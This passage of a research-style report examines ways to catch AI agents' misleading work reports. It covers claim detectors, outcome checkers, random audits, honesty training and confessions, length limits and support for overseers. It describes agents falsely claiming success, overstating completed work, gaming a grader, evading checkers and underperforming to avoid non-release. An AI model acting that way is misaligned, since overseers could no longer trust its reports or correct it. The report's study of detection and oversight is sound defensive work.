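They compared it with the same model given the same material and a plain question: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both methods ran on 419 reports. For the 2,356 claims that the researchers could score, the published percentages imply these counts:

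| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

The headline measure is macro-F1. For each class of claim, F1 combines precision (the share of the detector's verdicts for that class that are right) with recall (the share of the class that it finds):

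F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

FaithDetector had 90.9% precision and 87.0% recall on unfaithful claims, for an F1 of 88.9%. Its F1 on faithful claims was 97.2%. The average of the two, called macro-F1, was 93.1%, compared with 80.4% for the plain question. The 95% interval for the difference is 9.7 to 15.5 points, so the improvement is well established on this kind of report.

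In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the user had to click a button to load more entries. FaithDetector detected this error, which the plain question missed. But FaithDetector could also be too strict. When an agent claimed that an installation had created a certain file, FaithDetector rejected the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

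About 3% of the claims that FaithDetector left unflagged were unfaithful, compared with 21% of all claims. But if a report contained 20 unflagged claims and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was unfaithful would be about 49%. Unfaithful claims tend to cluster, so the true chance is probably lower.

#### The costs of relying on another model

The checker must read the whole trace as well as the report, and Yang and colleagues do not say how much this costs. They also caution that their labels may share some errors with the detector's verdicts, in which case the 93% would be too high. Similar models often make the same mistakes, as Sun and colleagues found with judges, so organisations should test a checker on failures from their own agents.

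FaithDetector checks the report only against the trace, so it could approve an accurate account of bad work or a report based on a forged tool result. An overseer who knows that a checker has approved the report may also look less closely at the work.

Developers could use the checker's verdicts as training rewards, but agents might then learn to evade the checker. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict what tools would return. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its judge scores without making the predictions more accurate.

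#### Checking the outcome before the agent stops

Software can also check an agent's claim that it has finished before accepting it. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet but declared the task complete after eight. A separate checker counted the cells, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 cities were present. This is one illustrative case, and the requirement was easy to count. A checker would have more trouble deciding whether a security review was complete.

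*RUIBench* (2026) offers broader evidence that a fresh judge can help catch false claims of success. When the agents Claude Code and Codex operated robots, they claimed success at the end of 82% and 71% of their failed attempts, respectively. In an analysis of 23 tasks, a fresh judge saw only the final images that the agents had already received. It recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's, so the agents often had evidence of their failure but did not act on it.

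Telling agents when individual actions had failed helped much less, reducing the share of failed attempts that they reported as successes from 87.5% to 81.2%. A robot can complete each movement correctly and still leave the object in the wrong place, so the check has to cover the final outcome. Judges did much worse in Advani's test with customer-service traces, where they couldn't see the database that recorded the outcome.

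### Random audits

A principal who cannot check everything can choose some items at random and examine them thoroughly. If a share *p* of a large set of items is defective and the audits never miss a defect, the probability that *n* audits find nothing is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Number of audits | Chance of finding nothing if 2% are defective | Chance of finding nothing if 10% are defective |
|---|---|---|
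| 10 | 82% | 35% |
| 30 | 55% | 4% |
| 100 | 13% | Below 0.01% |

Ten clean audits are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Thirty clean audits make a defect rate of 10% or more unlikely, but they are quite compatible with a rate of 2%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean audits the true defect rate is probably below 3/*n*. The audits must also be thorough. If they catch only half of the defects, thirty audits will find nothing 21% of the time when 10% of items are defective.

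Audits estimate quality, but they do not catch most defects. If 30 of 300 items are defective, auditing 30 at random will find about three and miss about 27. In the earlier example, a reviewer with 300 minutes caught 1.8 of the ten defects by spending three minutes on each of a hundred items, but would catch only about 0.9 by spending half an hour on each of ten random items. The reviewer would catch fewer defects but learn more about the quality of the work, because a thorough audit misses few of the defects in the items it covers.

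Auditing a sample of an agent's work is useful if the results change what happens to the other items. Suppose 30 audits find three defects. The 95% interval for the defect rate runs from about 2% to 27%, which is imprecise but enough to justify holding back the whole batch where a defect would be expensive. The auditor should choose the items after the agent has finished, so that the agent cannot take more care with them. This is an advantage over staged tests, which newer models may recognise.

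### Training agents to admit failure

All these checks would find fewer problems if agents reported their failures without prompting. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible. Some coding tasks required network access the agent did not have, or were too large to finish. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the web browser or removed something the request depended on, such as an image.

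| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |

These gaps are large, but the two models also differed in other ways, and the tests closely resembled the training tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models' results on OverclaimBench suggest that the improvement may not carry over to long tasks that an agent could finish but doesn't.

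OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further progress. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. It also failed to mention an unavailable search tool ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions it normally gives its models to prevent it. The ratios are therefore evidence of improvement, but they don't measure how often either model misleads people in ordinary use.

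The method depends on trainers knowing that a task is impossible. For example, they can disable a browser and then reward the agent for saying that it is broken. But when an agent skips 46 files in a review it could have completed, the grader has to find out that files were skipped before it can reward the agent for admitting it.

#### Confessions

OpenAI has also tried rewarding honesty separately from the work. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 that writes a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession. Nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can earn a reward for admitting it without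 losing the reward it got by cheating.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why this might work even if the grader is easy to fool. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, training will favour the trick. Now suppose a false confession would also fool its grader 50% of the time, but the grader would accept an honest one 90% of the time, because the model can point to exactly how it cheated. Training will then favour the honest confession.

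One test of this used writing tasks that set a word count for each sentence, such as a letter from a famous chef in sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that counted badly graded both the letters and the confessions. The model being trained learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The grader became less accurate on the letters during training, but the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all its failures.

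Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those with no violation, so the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher. For example, if it broke instructions in 40% of cases, it would have failed to confess 11% of the violations.

A later comparison by Barak and colleagues showed that training mattered most when the model had misbehaved. It became more likely to say it had failed an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, where the model could see that a high score would prevent its release. It sometimes admitted giving wrong answers without saying it had done so to keep its score down.

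Confessions only partly fix misleading work reports. Most of the violations that confessions missed occurred when the model was confused or did not realise it had made a mistake, so an agent that has lost track of which files it opened may not know it has anything to confess. An admission is easy to verify because it identifies the fault, but a confession that reports no faults is about as hard to verify as the work itself. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may be honest only about the questions that people thought to ask.

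The usual alternative to confessions is to monitor the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so a second source of evidence is more valuable. But confessions cannot yet replace monitoring the reasoning. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor given confessions did worse than one given the reasoning, although confessions helped in some. The work was a small-scale proof of concept and did not measure whether people who read confessions made better decisions.

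### Developers' written rules

Developers also state how their models should report their work. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. One of its five values is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Anthropic similarly asks its Claude models, in their constitution, to be honest about what they did and did not do, how confident they are and what mistakes they made.

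An agent that claims to have read 221 files after opening 175 breaks both rules. Yet the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5 misled readers in most of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. OpenAI published its new wording after releasing GPT-5.6, so the GPT-5.6 results do not test the updated rules. They do show that a published aim is poor evidence of how a model will report a long task.

A model could score well on broad measures of compliance and still misreport its work. OpenAI tested its models against the whole Model Spec and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures combine many kinds of behaviour, such as respecting the order of authority among instructions and handling risky requests.

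### Limits on length and number

Limiting how much an agent can submit would directly reduce the amount of work that reaches the overseer, which none of the remedies so far does. STOC 2027, a conference on theoretical computer science, allows each author at most five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. A principal could similarly limit an agent to five pull requests a day.

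The cap makes authors choose among their papers. The video is easier to make for someone who understands the proof, so it may restore some of the difference in effort that made writing a useful signal. Neither rule guarantees that a paper is correct, and a cap on each author does not limit total submissions, because more authors can submit. The conference has not yet taken place, so it is too early to say whether the rules improve reviewing.

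Limiting only the number of items an agent submits encourages larger ones. An agent that may open five pull requests can put twenty unrelated changes into them, so the principal has to limit size as well. A limit also means someone has to choose which work to submit. If 18 of an agent's 30 patches are good and it submits five at random, an average of three will be good. The reviewer has less to read, but the proportion of good patches stays the same. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents barely distinguished good patches from bad ones, so the selection should probably be based on outside tests.

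Developers can also penalise length instead of forbidding it. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8. Like length-controlled scoring, this makes it harder to gain points by writing more. But shorter answers receive a bonus, so the penalty for missing information has to outweigh the bonus.

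The main objection to length limits is that short reports can hide errors. The agents in OverclaimBench often misled readers even though they wrote only one-page briefs. An agent limited to 200 words may describe the result and leave out the assumption that makes it wrong. Lang and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent hides error messages and its short log looks better than an honest one.

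A sensible limit would therefore apply to descriptions of activity, but not to unfinished work, assumptions or known failures. In the invented report, the agent could leave out the tool calls but would still have to mention the 46 unopened files. The full trace should remain available for checking. Researchers have not tested such a limit on agents' work reports, so the right length is unknown.

### Supporting the overseer

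Even a short, accurate report needs a reader who is able and willing to question it. Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to help, based on research into automation and human attention. Some make people think before they approve:

- Overseers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
- At important decisions, the software asks what assumption the approval depends on.
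- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents the related changes together, so that the overseer does not have to approve every step.

Other proposals are aimed at employers, who could require breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the AI's work. The person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. Employers should also remove targets that reward the volume of output, such as the software company's request that its engineers merge twice as many pull requests.

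Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in agents' output to see whether overseers catch them, which can help estimate how many genuine errors they miss. Suppose a reviewer catches six of ten planted errors and finds 12 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as hard to find as planted ones, there were probably about 20, and the reviewer missed about eight. With only ten planted errors, this estimate is rough, and it will be too low if planted errors are easier to spot. Anthropic's vendor ran a test of this kind when it inserted dangerous commands among harmless ones.

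The same method works on agents. A principal could ask an agent to summarize a deliberately deleted file and see whether it reports that the file is missing. Auditors could also compare agents' summaries with their logs, as Smyth and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did for research. Planted errors, audits, breaks and rotations do not depend on tired overseers noticing that they are tired.

Mitchell and colleagues did not test these measures together, and some could backfire. They cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each item while approving just as many, but warn that employers could use such records to judge staff. Reviewers who know their employer is timing them can leave a page open without reading it.
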